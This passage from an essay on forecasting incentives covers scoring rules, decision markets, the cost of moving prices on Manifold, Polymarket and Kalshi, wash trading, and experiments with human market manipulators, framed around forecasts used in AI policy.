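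In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They offered one group $100 prizes for accuracy, judged against real outcomes, and another group the same prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, they drew the winners at random. On a scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for people scored on outcomes, −0.52 for people scored on agreement and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, people scored on outcomes did slightly better than those scored on agreement.

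The experiment shows that rewarding people for agreement can make them work as hard as rewarding them for accuracy. It is weaker evidence about questions that nobody can resolve, because the superforecasters whose forecasts served as the target were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. Two panels that score only each other have no such link to real outcomes.

When forecasters are rewarded for matching each other's forecasts, any answer that everyone expects can become the winning one. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They might all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Their solution relies on everyone knowing that at least one forecaster always does the work. They acknowledge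 that forecasters may still copy a bias they expect in the group they are scored against, ignore evidence that only they have seen, or collude with a friend in that group.

Reciprocal scoring has a further weakness. It can restrain one biased expert among neutral ones, but it can't correct an outside interest that a whole field shares. Adding such an interest, v, to the researchers' own model shows why. Suppose a forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake with a weight of $1, and the organiser adds a reward for agreement with a weight of $9. If she alone has an outside interest of 20 cents, both weights limit how far she shifts her report, and she moves it by one point. But if everyone on both panels has that interest and knows that the others do, they all expect the target to move too. The reward for agreement then restrains nobody, even if its weight is raised to $9,000, and everyone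 shifts by ten points.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions in a 169-person forecasting tournament on existential risk. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, and the spread of their answers shrank by 38% over the tournament. By December 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected a system to meet a stricter set of criteria by April 2030. If the Metaculus forecasters are even roughly right, the superforecasters were converging on a date decades too late, and the scoring rule rewarded them for agreeing on it.

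### When the forecast triggers a decision

So far, each extra point of probability has been treated as worth the same amount. But officials often act when a forecast crosses a threshold, so a small lie that pushes it across can be worth a great deal.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who must hold a ceremony either in the park or in a banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner, for the chance of rain. Suppose the mayor moves indoors at 40%, the forecaster believes the chance is 30%, and he gets $50 if she chooses the hall. He needs to exaggerate by only ten points. Under a scoring rule whose payments are proportional to a constant c, this costs him 10 cents when c is $10. The mayor would need a c of $5,000 to deter him, and $500,000 if he believed the chance was 39%.

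Boutilier proposes compensating the forecaster for the decision he dislikes. If the mayor pays him $50 whenever she chooses the park, he receives $50 either way, and an ordinary scoring rule then makes honesty his best policy. Boutilier proves that in every rule that works in this setting, the payment and the forecaster's own interest add up to a proper scoring rule.

The mayor must know about the $50, but an estimate of the amount is enough. If her estimate is off by $5 and c is $500, he can profit from lying only when his belief is within ten percentage points of the threshold, because a ten-point lie costs him $5. Boutilier derives general limits of this kind and shows that the penalty has to be steep only near the thresholds where the decision changes.

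Offsetting forecasters' outside interests with payments is hard in AI policy. A regulator would have to work out how much a company stands to lose from a stricter rule and pay it that sum if the rule passed. The experts with the largest conflicts of interest would receive the most money, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate their conflicts.

### Forecasts for options that nobody takes

A law on AI may change the risk that people are forecasting, whereas the mayor's choice of venue does not affect the weather. Officials considering such a law therefore need a separate forecast for each option. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets for this purpose. Traders bet on what would happen under each option, the decision-maker picks one, and the organiser cancels all bets on the others.

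In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that such a scheme doesn't reliably reward honesty if the decision-maker takes the option with the best forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is one third.

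If she says so, the company chooses wind. She earns nothing because she has not improved the wind forecast, and the organiser cancels the bets on solar, where she could have improved the forecast. She does better by claiming that wind has no chance. The company then chooses solar, and she expects to collect a reward for correcting the solar forecast. Nobody discovers that she lied about wind, because the company never builds the wind farm. She has this incentive to lie even without an outside interest, and a stake in the solar industry would strengthen it.

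Chen and colleagues prove that a market can reward honesty about every option only if the decision-maker has some chance of taking each one. She must choose at random, giving every option at least a small probability, and divide the expert's score by the probability of the option she takes. If an option has a 1% chance, a $10 reward becomes $1,000 when she takes it. On average, the expert then faces the same rewards as if every option were tested.

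*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that the decision-maker can still heavily favour the best option in the lottery. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that if two or more forecasters compete so that one's gain is another's loss, she can even leave out the worst options and still reward honest forecasts for the rest.

Governments can rarely use even this version. A minister would have to commit to drawing lots and then adopt the policy drawn, even if the forecasts had just rated it worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts may not believe such a promise, and if they don't, the incentive disappears. Ministers also have to justify their decisions to courts and voters, and a decision to release a dangerous model can't be reversed. Randomising is more realistic for small, repeated choices, such as which companies an inspector audits first.

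The other fix is to ask one expert for a recommendation and pay her a share of the result. Suppose the energy company offers her 5% of a possible $1 million profit. Her share would average $20,000 with wind and about $16,700 with solar, so she recommends wind, and the company can follow her advice without a lottery. This works for only one expert at a time, and an outside interest can still change her recommendation. She would recommend solar if she stood to gain $5,000 elsewhere from the company choosing it.

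A share of the outcome is also hard to define for AI policy, because nobody can measure the profit from preventing a disaster. Much of the benefit of a good law might also come decades later, so delay and uncertainty would shrink this reward as well.

Forecasts for different policy options can also mislead even when everyone is honest. In an example from Karger and colleagues, a forecaster might expect more pandemic deaths if a mask mandate passes, even though she thinks masks save lives, because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. Similarly, forecasters might think an AI disaster more likely if a strict licensing law passes, because legislators would pass one only after some alarming event. An opponent of licensing could accurately quote the forecasts with and without the law and still give the impression that the law causes disasters. Karger and colleagues avoid this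 by asking what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

An accurate forecast may be impossible when a public warning can lead people to prevent the event. Suppose a government will restrict a type of AI system if forecasters put the risk of a serious accident at 20% or more. The risk is 30% without restrictions and 2% with them. Any forecast of 20% or more would reduce the risk to 2%, and any lower forecast would leave it at 30%, so no published forecast could match the resulting risk.

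A scoring rule still rewards some answers more than others. With c = $10, a forecaster who reports 30% expects to lose 98 cents, and one who reports 2% expects to lose $2.88. The expected loss is smallest, at 52 cents, for a report of exactly 20%, which is just enough to make the government act. The forecaster does well because her forecast makes the outcome easier to predict, even if the restrictions do society far more harm than the accidents would. Sempere and Lawsen likewise point out that the most accurate forecast may not do the most good. Different forecasts about Ebola, for example, may provoke different responses and so lead to different numbers of deaths.

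Her record will also be hard to judge. If she gives 50 such warnings at 20% and the government acts on each, about one accident will follow instead of ten. A critic could conclude that she exaggerates, although the warnings worked. But a campaigner who had exaggerated could also claim that the warnings prevented accidents, and nobody could tell from the accident record alone which of them was telling the truth.

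Competition between forecasters removes one motive for manipulation. In the scheme from *Joint Scoring Rules*, a forecaster who makes the outcome easier to predict helps her rival as much as herself, so she gains nothing by steering the decision toward predictable outcomes. She may still want to steer it because of an outside interest.

Forecasters could instead give two numbers, such as 30% if the government does nothing and 2% if it acts. Both can be correct, and officials would find them more useful than a single figure. But once the government has acted, nobody can check the 30% figure that led it to act, which is also the one a manipulator would most want to inflate.

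## What it costs to move the price in a thin market

Traders who push a market price away from the true probability overpay for their shares, which discourages manipulation much as a scoring rule discourages false forecasts. How much they overpay depends on the market maker's formula or, if there is no market maker, on what other traders are offering to sell.

### A trade under Manifold's formula

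Manifold's market maker is a formula. Rasooly and Rozzi describe a simple version called the constant-product rule. The market maker holds a reserve of y "yes" shares and n "no" shares. The price of a yes share is n/(n + y), so yes shares are cheaper when the market maker holds more of them.

Suppose a trader spends x units of currency on yes shares. The market maker first turns her money into x new yes shares and x new no shares, which it can safely do because exactly one share in each pair will pay out one unit. It then gives her just enough yes shares, q, to bring the product of its two reserves back to its old value:

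(y + x − q)(n + x) = yn.

If a market maker holds 1,000 yes shares and 1,000 no shares, the price is 50%. A manipulator has to spend about 106 units to push it to 55%. Her payment raises both reserves to 1,106, and the market maker then gives her 201 yes shares, which leaves it with 905. The new price is 1,106/(1,106 + 905), or 55%.

She has paid an average of 52.5 units per hundred shares. If 50% was the right probability, her 201 shares are worth about 100.5 units on average, so her expected loss is about 5 units. Larger pushes in the same market cost far more:

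| Push from 50% to | Units spent | Shares received | Expected loss if 50% was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 106 | 201 | 5 |
| 60% | 225 | 408 | 21 |
| 75% | 732 | 1,155 | 155 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 2,667 | 667 |

Moving the price ten points instead of five roughly doubles the spending but quadruples the expected loss. The spending grows without limit as the price approaches 100%. Every figure in the table is proportional to the reserves, so a market with 10,000 shares of each kind would cost ten times as much to move.

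When Rasooly and Rozzi ran their experiment in 2023–24, a dollar bought 100 units of mana, Manifold's play money. The five-point push would have taken just over a dollar, with an expected loss of five cents. In April 2024 Manifold announced that it would cut mana's value in charitable donations by 90%, which made the loss even smaller for anyone who thought of mana as money for charity.

Manifold's actual formula adds a weight, w, and keeps y^w · n^(1−w) constant instead of yn. The weight lets a market open far from 50% without leaving shares out of the reserves. Under the simple rule, a creator who pays for 1,000 shares of each kind and wants an opening price of 20% has to leave out 750 of the no shares. With a weight of 0.2, all 2,000 shares can stay in. The two rules are identical for markets that open at 50%.

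### Money tied up and money lost

The trader ties up 106 units and could lose all of them, but her expected loss is only 5. If nobody else trades, she can sell the shares back along the same path and recover everything except fees, so keeping a false price up for an afternoon may cost her almost nothing.

Other traders push the price back to varying degrees, and restoring it adds to her costs. Each new push from 50% to 55% ties up another 106 units and adds 5 to her expected loss. If she repeated it every day for 30 days, she would tie up about 3,170 units and expect to lose about 150.

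A question that takes years to resolve is also more expensive to manipulate if the manipulator holds her shares to the end. Suppose the units are dollars, the market resolves in ten years and she could earn 5% a year elsewhere. The $100.50 she expects to receive is then worth about $62 today, so the five-point push costs her about $44 instead of $5. But the delay also discourages traders who might correct the price, because they too would have to lock up money for ten years, or find someone to buy them out, to collect a small profit.

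Rasooly and Rozzi's spending gives some idea of what it costs to move a price. Their main experiment included only cheap markets, because they skipped any that would have taken more than 200 mana, or $2, to move five points. They later moved prices by four points in 110 Manifold markets that ran on a currency redeemable for dollars, with a limit of $500 per trade. This cost $15.72 per market on average and $175 at most. Manifold closed most of these markets in February 2025.

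### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Robin Hanson, who proposed decision markets, published another pricing formula in 2002. His logarithmic market scoring rule has a setting, b, which the market's sponsor chooses. The larger b is, the less each trade moves the price. Raising the price of yes from p to p′ costs a trader

b · ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. In return she gets b · [ln(p′/(1 − p′)) − ln(p/(1 − p))] yes shares. If p was right, each share is worth p on average. Subtracting the value of the shares from their cost gives her expected loss:

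b · [p · ln(p/p′) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′))].

The part in square brackets is the relative entropy of p and p′, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. For small pushes, it grows with the square of the gap between p and p′, so small lies cost very little, as they do under an ordinary scoring rule.

With b = 100, moving the price from 20% to 40% requires about 29 units. The trader receives 98 "yes" shares, worth about 20 units if 20% was right, so she expects to lose about 9. Moving the price from 40% to 20% requires about 69 units, because she has to buy "no" shares, which cost 0.6 to 0.8 units each. If 40% was right, she expects to lose about 10. Someone who wants an AI disaster to look unlikely may therefore need more cash than someone who wants it to look likely, but would not expect to lose much more.

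An outside interest affects a trader here much as it affects a forecaster under a scoring rule. Suppose b is $100, the price is 50%, and a trader who agrees with that price would gain 50 cents outside the market for each percentage point she adds. If the price stays where she leaves it, she does best by pushing it to about 62%. She gains $5.90 from the higher price and loses an expected $2.87 on the trade.

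The sponsor of a market that opens at 50% also risks losing up to b · ln 2, or about 69 units when b is 100. Making manipulation expensive requires risking much more. For the push from 20% to 40% to cost an expected $1,000, b would have to be about $10,900, and the sponsor of such a market could lose up to about $7,600. Whether that subsidy is worth paying depends on who relies on the price.

### Order books and price impact

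Polymarket and Kalshi use order books, which list the prices at which traders are offering to buy and sell. A market's depth is the amount on offer near the current price. Suppose the price is 40 cents and sellers are offering 200 shares at 41 cents, 300 at 45 cents and 500 at 50 cents. A buyer who takes the first 500 shares spends $217, after which nobody will sell for less than 50 cents. If the true probability is 40%, her shares are worth $200, so she expects to lose $17. Without the 300 shares on offer at 45 cents, she would have needed to spend only $82 to have the same effect.

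Offers to buy "no" shares also count towards this depth. If one trader will pay 70 cents for a "yes" share and another will pay 30 cents for a "no" share, Polymarket can lock up their combined dollar and create a share for each of them (Tsang and Yang, 2026, *The Anatomy of Polymarket*).

Markets are often thin when the probability is low, as it would be for many questions about AI catastrophe. Dubach's *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* reports a gap of 13 to 18% between the best offers to buy and to sell on the tenth of Polymarket contracts with the lowest probabilities. This gap makes trading more expensive both for a manipulator and for anyone who wants to correct the price.

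Polymarket's public blockchain records show completed trades but not the offers open at the time. Tsang and Yang therefore used completed trades to estimate price impact, which is how far the price moved for a given amount of net buying. They studied "yes" shares on Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election, comparing each hour's net buying with the change in the log-odds of the price, ln(p/(1 − p)). They used log-odds because a move of a few points matters more at 10% than at 50%. They repeated the estimate every day, using the previous 30 days of trading.

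The coefficient peaked at about 0.518 per million dollars in the early months of the market. It fell to about 0.04 after September 2024 and to about 0.01 by October. Starting from 50%, a net purchase of $1 million would have been associated with a rise of about 13 points at the peak, but only a quarter of a point in October. These coefficients imply that moving the price ten points from 50% would have taken about $0.8 million at the peak, $10 million at 0.04 and $40 million at 0.01.

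The early figure needs care because only about $0.85 million changed hands in the Trump market in all of January 2024, and about $1 million in March, so a single purchase of $1 million would have been far outside anything the researchers observed. News also both raises the price and attracts buyers, which makes buying seem to move the price more than it does. Tsang and Yang acknowledge that the coefficient can't show why a price moved. The fall is still too large to dismiss, and it fits the growth in trading, which reached $391 million in October.

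Few markets attract that much money. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on the 2026 US congressional elections, across Kalshi, Polymarket and Polymarket's separate US platform. By 10 August, traders had bet $133 million, but 95% of Kalshi's volume was in 50 of the 470 races. The briefing reports that 87% of markets had a volume below $10,000. In 69% of those with offers in their order books at the time, $100 would have moved the price by five cents or more.

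The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's press release, *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026), describes the 87% differently, as markets with either low volume or very few traders. By either description, most of the markets were thin. They were three months from election day, and in 2024 traders had placed only 8% of their money by that point, so some of these markets will have become deeper before the vote.

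The markets also had few participants. In 80% of the Polymarket markets, 100 or fewer wallets (trading accounts) had placed a bet, and one person can own several. The busiest 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of the trading volume in Polymarket's congressional markets.

### How deep AI markets are

Traders put most of their AI money on questions that will resolve soon. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on a new OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in one week. In about June 2026, a Polymarket question on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of that month had a volume of $1.82 million, according to the market tracker Struct.

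Questions about AGI attract less trading. Struct showed that 504 traders had traded $78,000 on whether OpenAI would announce by the end of 2026 that it had created AGI. At around the same time, Solflare's *Big Tech & Business* listed a volume of about $810,000 for Kalshi's "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?", where "before 2030" was priced at 46%. The 12,000 mana traded on Manifold's copy of the Metaculus AGI question would have been worth $120 at the 2023–24 rate.

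These figures are volumes, but a manipulator needs to know the market's depth. For the OpenAI announcement market, Struct also listed $9,139 of "liquidity", which normally means the total value of the offers waiting in the order book. It doesn't show how the offers were spread across prices, so we can only roughly estimate the cost of moving the price ten points. Suppose half the money was on the side that a buyer would trade against. Raising the price ten points would then have cost about $900 if a fifth of that half lay within ten points of the price, or about $4,600 if all of it did.

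She would lose only part of this. If the price started at 10% and she pushed it to 20%, she would pay about 15 cents on average for shares worth 10 cents, so she would expect to lose a third of her money, or between $300 and $1,500. An investor with $1 million in AI stocks would gain $1,000 if the higher probability raised their value by 0.1%. The push would pay for itself at the lower end of that range of losses but not at the upper end, and at neither if traders corrected the price before stock prices reacted.

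Depth can also change within minutes. Traders who see an unexplained purchase may cancel their offers, which makes it cheaper to push the price further, or add new ones because they think the buyer is wrong. A snapshot of the order book shows the cost of moving the price briefly but is a poor guide to the cost of holding it there.

### Why volume overstates depth

A price can be easy to move even when trading volume is high, though journalists and traders often treat high volume as a sign that it is hard to move. Volume adds up all past trades, including those from months ago, while depth depends on the offers available now. Two people who pass the same 100 shares back and forth can create a large volume without leaving any offers for anyone else. Risk.net's *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* found patchy liquidity and large price impacts in contracts on financial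 and economic events, even though the two platforms' combined volume was close to $100 billion.

Some of the headline volume figures are also too high because they count each trade twice. Every trade on Polymarket leaves two records on the blockchain, one for each side, and Slivkoff (2025) found in *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted* that most analyses and dashboards had added both. Protos points out in *Polymarket volume misreported as data providers double-count trades, report* that Slivkoff works for Paradigm, an investor in Polymarket's rival Kalshi, but anyone can check the blockchain records. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective counted only one side of each trade on all three platforms so that it could compare them.

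In 2024, Polymarket's website reported $2.7 billion of bets on the presidential election, but the research firm Inca Digital found about $1.75 billion in actual transactions. Schwartz (2024), in *Election betting site Polymarket gives Trump a 67% chance of winning*, reports that another firm, Chaos Labs, attributed the gap to the site counting each share as a dollar, even a one-cent share in a candidate with no real chance.

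### Wash trading

In wash trading, people trade with themselves or with partners to inflate a market's volume. Nobody's overall position changes, so apart from paying fees, the traders risk only that a stranger will fill one of their orders. US law prohibits the practice. Until at least the autumn of 2025, it was hard to detect on Polymarket because one person could open many anonymous wallets.

*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding groups of wallets that trade mostly with each other. The method first scores each wallet by how often it closes the positions it has opened. Honest market makers also close positions often, so the method repeatedly adjusts each wallet's score towards the scores of its trading partners. This lowers the score of a market maker who trades with the general public, while wallets in a closed circle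 keep high scores. The method then flags trades between high-scoring wallets as probable wash trades.

"Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading" flagged nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume from November 2022 to October 2025, and 14% of the 1.26 million wallets that had ever traded. The weekly share of volume flagged peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back to about 20% by early October. Over the whole period, the share was 45% in sports markets, 17% in election markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets. Because the share varied so much, the overall 25% is not a reliable estimate of how much volume is fake in any particular AI market.

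Sirolly and colleagues stress that these are estimates, because no record proves which trades were fictitious. They found supporting evidence, such as money sent directly between the flagged wallets and display names shared by several wallets. In October 2024, Chaos Labs used a different method and attributed about a third of the volume in the presidential market to wash trading. The two results cover different periods, but both suggest a substantial problem.

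Most wash traders probably don't care about the displayed probability. Crypto platforms often reward active users with free tokens, so people inflate their trading in the hope of a larger share. Polymarket's chief marketing officer promised a token in October 2025, and in April 2026 Fortune (2026) still described this expectation as a reason to distrust the platform's volume. Polymarket also charged no trading fees during the period that Sirolly and colleagues studied, which made fake trades almost free. But the groups of wallets they identified typically lost money overall, because outsiders sometimes intercepted their orders.

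Wash trades, in which the same person is both buyer and seller, don't make a price harder to move. Yash Kanoria, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune (2025) that they add neither liquidity nor information. The two orders fill each other immediately, so neither is left to absorb a manipulator's purchase.

Wash trades, in which a trader buys from herself, can make a manipulated price more influential. By default, Polymarket's home page ranks markets by their volume over the previous 24 hours, and readers tend to assume that a busy market reflects the views of many people. A manipulator could move the price of a thin AI market with a few hundred dollars of real purchases, then trade with herself at the new price so that more people see it and fewer doubt it.

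## The argument that manipulators improve prices, and its laboratory tests

In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, a prediction market on political events in the Middle East. Traders would have bet, for example, on how the chance of unrest in Saudi Arabia depended on whether American troops left the country. Critics described it as a market in terrorist attacks. On 28 July Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan called for an immediate halt, and the government abandoned the project within days.

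The economist Joseph Stiglitz (2003), in *Terrorism*, thought that a market for predicting terrorist attacks faced a dilemma. If people traded anonymously, somebody could manipulate the price, particularly if there were few participants, and create a false sense of security or alarm. If they traded under their own names, anyone who knew about a planned attack would stay away. Markets on AI have a similar problem, since an employee who knows her company's plans is unlikely to bet on them openly.

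Robin Hanson, who helped design the Policy Analysis Market, argued in his chapter *Foul Play in Information Markets* that people who trade to mislead should usually make prices more accurate.

### Why a manipulator might help

Hanson notes that in all known speculative markets, people make many trades for reasons other than information, such as misjudging the odds or wanting insurance. Economists call these people noise traders. They lose money on average, and their losses are the main reward for people who trade on good information. Hanson counts a manipulator as a noise trader because her reason for buying is unrelated to what she knows about the event.

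Informed traders respond to extra noise by betting more, since they expect to win more. If they have enough money between them, their bets cancel the noise. The higher profits also give people a reason to gather more information, which can leave the price more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, expressed this argument mathematically by adapting a standard model from the economist Albert Kyle. In a simplified version, one trader learns the true value of a share, while noise traders buy or sell random amounts. Market makers with plenty of money see the total orders, but not who placed them, and set the price at their best estimate of the value. If σ is the standard deviation of the share's value and u is the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders, the informed trader expects a profit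 of σu/2. Her trading halves the variance of the price error, however large u is.

Suppose σ is 20 cents and u is 1,000 shares. The informed trader expects to make $100, and her trading reduces the typical error from 20 cents to about 14. But if it costs $150 to find out the true value, nobody will do so, and the error stays at 20 cents. Suppose a manipulator's unpredictable orders then raise u to 2,000 shares. The manipulator's expected losses raise the informed trader's expected profit to $200, which is enough to cover the research, so somebody does it and the error falls to about 14 cents.

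Traders also correct for any manipulation they expect. In the original market, with u at 1,000, every 100 shares of unexpected buying raises the price by one cent. If the market makers expect a manipulator to buy 500 shares and she does, the price does not change. It rises by 10 cents if she buys 1,500 and falls by 5 cents if she buys none. In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator's average target price therefore has no effect on prices, while greater uncertainty about her target can improve average accuracy.

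In *Rah Price Manipulators*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that manipulators make prices more accurate on average, across all the cases that might arise. He accepts that a single trade can move a price if other traders think the buyer may know something and can't tell how keen she is to manipulate. An official who consults one price before one vote may therefore still see a price distorted by manipulation.

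Hanson also describes an exception in which terrorists, mainly before their largest attacks, might distort a market on whether an attack will happen. The price could then be right more often and still fail to predict the attacks that mattered most. People with an interest in AI policy have a similar reason to save their money for the week before a vote, so a market could become more accurate over the year but less accurate in that week.

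He adds that the fair comparison is with other sources of forecasts, not with a perfect one. Interested parties can also sway committees and supposedly independent agencies, and nobody profits from correcting their forecasts.

### Applying the argument to long-dated AI questions

Recent evidence suggests that uninformed traders lose enough money to pay for others' activity, at least on a large platform. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi. Traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly resolved "no", and the money they lost helped market makers cover their own losses to better-informed traders, though this doesn't show that anyone spent the money on research.

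Questions about AGI offer much smaller rewards. Winning all the mana traded in Manifold's copy of the Metaculus AGI question would have earned someone only about $120, and few people would do weeks of research for that. A manipulator might increase the reward, but she can move such a thin market with so little money that others would still have little to win.

Research may also reveal little about when AGI will arrive. Suppose it could explain only a tenth of the variance in the share's value in the example above. The expected profit would fall from $100 to $32, and trading on the research would reduce the typical error only from 20 cents to 19.5 cents. More noise would raise the profit, but it couldn't produce information that doesn't yet exist.

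Even a trader who knows the right probability has less reason to correct a manipulated price when the market takes longer to resolve. Suppose the true chance of an event is 50%, the market resolves in ten years and she could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A "no" share is then worth about 31 cents to her today, so she won't buy one until the price of "yes" reaches 69%. Likewise, she won't buy "yes" until its price falls to 31%. Between those prices, a manipulator can move the forecast without giving such a trader a reason to correct it. The range is narrower if traders expect to sell early at a profit or if the platform pays interest on their stakes.

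One condition of the argument is that traders are unsure which way a manipulator will push the price. This condition does seem to hold for AI forecasts, because some people with outside interests in them want to push them up and others want to push them down.

Work on stock markets gives another reason for doubt. Aggarwal and Wu (2006) modelled manipulators who trade alongside people seeking information about a share's true value. In their model, adding information seekers increases competition for shares, which makes it easier for a manipulator to trade and can make the market less efficient. In US enforcement cases, manipulators were typically people who could plausibly have had inside information, such as company insiders and brokers. These cases cover only the manipulators whom regulators caught, but the finding is relevant to AI markets, where other traders may assume that a large buyer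 works at an AI company.

### Experiments with paid manipulators

In the first of the main laboratory tests (Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006), people traded an asset with three possible payouts. The experimenters ruled out one payout for half the traders and a different one for the other half, so together the traders had enough information to work out the actual payout. In some markets, the experimenters also paid certain traders a bonus that rose with the median price. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports that the other traders allowed for this and the manipulation was ineffective.

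This was a mild test, because everyone knew that the manipulators wanted a higher price. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) also points out that prices in this experiment did not fully reflect the traders' combined information even without manipulators, so there was less accuracy to lose.

In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who used the prices to predict whether an asset would be worth 0 or 100. Manipulators received a bonus for each observer who predicted a chosen value, but they also kept their trading profits and bore their losses. The manipulators tried to move prices, yet the observers' predictions were no less accurate.

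Deck and colleagues made the manipulators much stronger. Eight traders again bought and sold an asset worth 0 or 100, and each received a private hint that was right two times in three. Forecasters watched the trading and divided a budget between the two outcomes. In 16 of 20 three-minute rounds, a manipulator joined with a third of all the money in the market. She knew the asset's true value and lost nothing if her trades went badly. Her pay, up to $12.50 a round, depended only on how much the forecasters put on the wrong outcome.

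In two sessions without manipulators, average prices had correlations of 0.69 and 0.59 with the value implied by the traders' combined hints. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02, and forecasters did no better than chance. The average bets of the ten forecasters who had never taken part in such a market were negatively correlated with the truth (−0.51).

The manipulators mostly made prices uninformative rather than making the wrong outcome look certain. The average price was about 8 points from 50 when a manipulator was present and 16 when none was. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the offers to buy and sell. The balance between offers to buy and offers to sell still contained information, and the most successful forecasters used it. Deck and colleagues ask whether a more sophisticated manipulator could exploit the forecasters' reliance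 on this balance. A manipulator could presumably do so by placing misleading offers as well.

The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds, while the ordinary traders lost 9% of their starting money on average. In Hanson's argument, manipulators lose money to the other traders. These manipulators probably profited because they already knew the answer, so nobody could beat them by being better informed. An AI company that wanted to hide the date of its next model would have the same advantage.

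Several differences could explain why Deck and colleagues' manipulators succeeded where the earlier ones failed. The earlier manipulators paid for their own losses. They also shared their markets with others who had the same goal, so each had a reason to let someone else pay to move the price. Deck and colleagues changed the manipulators' funding, pay and knowledge at once, so their experiment can't show which change mattered most. They ran only one session with manipulators, and a different group of eight traders might have resisted better.

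None of these experiments tested the most surprising part of Hanson's argument, because the organisers handed out all the private information and traders could not respond to a manipulator by doing more research. The early results support the claim that manipulators needn't make prices worse, but not the claim that manipulators improve them.

### A simulated market with one large trader

Researchers can vary a manipulator's wealth more easily in computer simulations than in experiments. Smart and colleagues simulated an election market with 100 ordinary traders and one "whale", a trader with far more money than anyone else. At each step, the ordinary traders receive new evidence that is noisy but right on average. They use it to update their beliefs and choose their bets, while the whale never changes her mind.

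If the other traders' beliefs are right on average and the price has settled, the price error is the whale's share of the money multiplied by the error in her valuation. A whale with 40% of the money who trades as if a 50% chance were 60% moves the price by four points. Smart and colleagues say a whale needs roughly 40% of the money to distort the price meaningfully with their settings, but this is not a general threshold. The same whale would move the price by 20 points if she traded as if the chance were 100%. In a market with 23 traders, one person might also acquire a 40% share quite cheaply.

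How long a distortion lasts depends on how much the other traders rely on the market price. In the simulations, low or moderate herding, where traders base part of their valuation on that price, made little difference to the speed of recovery. When traders relied entirely on the price, it recovered more slowly and began to oscillate.

The researchers' equations give a rough estimate of how long the price takes to recover from a single shock, assuming that a tenth of the gap between the price and the traders' average valuation closes at each step. With the model's usual level of stubbornness, half the error disappears in about 7 steps if nobody herds, about 10 if traders give the price a weight of 25%, and about 105 if they give it 90%. At 100%, the error never fully disappears, because nobody uses outside evidence.

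These steps do not correspond to days, and Rasooly and Rozzi could still detect the effect of their pushes on real Manifold prices after 60 days. The simulation also assumes that everyone keeps receiving free evidence about the truth. That is optimistic for AGI questions, where traders may learn little for months and have mostly each other's forecasts to go on. Smart and colleagues did not give their whale an outside interest, so the simulation does not show when manipulation would be worth the cost.

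### When suspicion does the damage

Manipulation also affects people who read prices but never trade. Choo and colleagues studied this in 14 sessions at the University of Exeter, each with eight traders and four "managers". Each session had 14 rounds, for a total of 196 markets. In every round, one of three states was true. Half the traders were told that one of the two false states was false, and the other half were told this about the second false state. The traders then had two minutes to trade three securities, one for each state, and only the true state's security paid out.

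The managers saw the prices of completed trades and voted on a policy. They earned 400 units if they adopted the policy that matched the true state and lost 400 if they adopted either of the others. They could also keep the status quo and earn a guaranteed 100 units, so a policy was worth choosing only if they thought it at least 62.5% likely to be right.

In some rounds, two of the eight traders became manipulators. They would earn 1,000 units if the managers chose a policy that the manipulators knew to be wrong. In half the sessions, the organisers told everyone whether manipulators were active. In the other half, they told the managers and ordinary traders only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were active.

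| Situation | True state had the highest price | Managers' votes that followed the highest price | Managers adopted the right policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew it | 93% | 89% | 93% |
| No manipulators, but people suspected them | 95% | 76% | 76% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew it | 75% | 59% | 59% |
| Manipulators, but people only suspected them | 68% | 58% | 43% |

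The manipulators made prices less accurate. They also profited, earning an average of 605 units when everyone knew about them and 667 when people only suspected them. They would have earned 250 if they had done nothing and the managers had chosen the right policy. As in Deck and colleagues' experiment, they were better at hiding the truth than at promoting a particular falsehood.

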